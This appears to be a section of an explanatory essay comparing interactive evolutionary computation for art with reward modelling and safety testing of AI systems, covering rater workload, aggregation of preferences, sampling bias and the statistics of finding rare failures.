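A new site of this kind has few pictures to build on, so *Boosting interactive evolution using human computation* suggests paying people to make the first ones. In its experiments, paid work was more effective when a program first generated a varied set of pictures using an automatic measure of aesthetic quality. Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, instead combined several participants' judgements to guide a search through pictures from a neural network.

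### What carries over to reward models

The IEC studies above don't compare their methods with reward modelling or safety testing, so this comparison is an inference from the two sets of evidence.

The 100 to 400 judgements that an IEC user gives can't serve as a limit for raters. In the budget for 20,000 comparisons, each of the 30 raters made about 960 judgements, spread over five weeks at 40 a day. Each judgement also takes longer. If a person needs three seconds to judge a picture, 400 pictures take 20 minutes, while 400 comparisons of chatbot responses at four minutes each take nearly 27 hours. A cap on raters' work should therefore be in hours, and a developer has to find it by measuring the raters' own accuracy.

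Picbreeder users don't have to agree, because someone who dislikes a picture can ignore it or evolve it in another direction. A reward model, by contrast, combines its raters' preferences into one score, so more raters help only when they share a standard for the score to estimate, or when the developer is content with an average.

In IEC, each choice determines what the user sees next. Most preference datasets come in batches that the developer chose in advance, so many raters can work at once. Anthropic's weekly retraining and active selection fall in between. But letting each choice steer the next produces a narrow set of examples. Someone who breeds blue pictures for 15 generations provides a lot of information about shades of blue and almost none about red. This doesn't matter to that user, but a reward model trained on those choices would be bad at scoring red pictures.

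The most important difference is that a reward model's mistakes can last longer than those of the surrogate, the learned scoring function in IEC. In most IEC programs, the user sees the candidates that the surrogate recommends and can reject the bad ones on the next screen. Nobody reads most of the responses that a reward model scores, so its mistakes can keep shaping the language model throughout training.

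Takagi's survey includes an early example of training a model to replace human feedback. To teach a robot to avoid obstacles, a user shone a light on its sensors whenever it behaved badly. A program used these corrections to build a model of the user's preferences, which then replaced the user as the robot continued to evolve. This saved the user time, but left nobody to correct the model.

| Remedy | Result in IEC | Equivalent in rating AI outputs |
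|---|---|---|
| Coarse rating scales | Less fatigue in tests with people | Common; developers often reduce the answers to a simple preference for training |
| Paired comparisons | Faster search in simulation, but on harder tasks only after about 40 generations | The standard format for reward models |
| Eye-tracking | No measured result | No close equivalent; time logs are the nearest |
| Learned scoring function | 51% less effort in one application | The reward model itself, and active selection |
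| Many users | Almost 10,000 pictures from over 1,000 people | Standard, but developers pool the verdicts into one model |
| User control over the search | Longer steps, but a faster search and a better result | Unsuitable for most datasets, because each rater would narrow the range of examples |

The case for coarse scales may be even stronger for reward models, because people in Ghafouri and colleagues' data often gave very different scores to similar material on a 100-point scale. Paired comparisons have an extra advantage for reward models because they don't require every rater to use a scale in the same way.

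### Why one good candidate takes fewer judgements

An IEC user can succeed with a few hundred judgements because one good result is enough. Finding the best of 16 candidates takes 15 comparisons if the user makes no mistakes. Ranking all 16 takes at least 45, because there are about 21 trillion possible orders and each comparison can at best halve the number that remain. With 1,000 candidates, finding the best takes 999 comparisons and ranking them all takes at least about 8,500. A reward model's task is harder still, because it has to rank new responses to new prompts.

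Sometimes a developer doesn't need a reward model. A company that wants one slogan could have a language model write 20, choose a few, ask for 20 variations on those, and repeat. Reading the 200 slogans from ten rounds would take perhaps half an hour. The choices would be of little use for judging another company's slogans and no use for judging medical advice.

IEC also tolerates mistakes better than reward models and safety evaluations do. If a user overlooks a good picture, similar ones may well appear in the next generation. Takagi cites simulations, based on measured fluctuations in people's judgements, in which the fluctuations had little effect on the search. A reward model needs extra labels to make up for random errors, and in a test for rare failures, false alarms can far outnumber the real failures.

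If 1% of possible pictures would satisfy a user and the program shows 300 at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one will satisfy the user. The same formula gives 299 responses for detecting a failure rate of 1%. The user can stop at the first good picture, but a safety tester who finds no failures in 300 responses has to check more to rule out any lower failure rate.

Breeding improves the user's chances further, because good pictures become more common with each generation. But it doesn't help a tester estimate a failure rate. If a tester bred prompts until half of them made the system fail, the 50% failure rate would apply only to the bred prompts.

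A search of this kind is still a good way to find out whether a system can fail, since one confirmed failure shows that it can. But if the tester finds no failures, the whole session counts as a single trial by Kaur's reasoning about adaptive attacks, even if the tester judged 400 responses.
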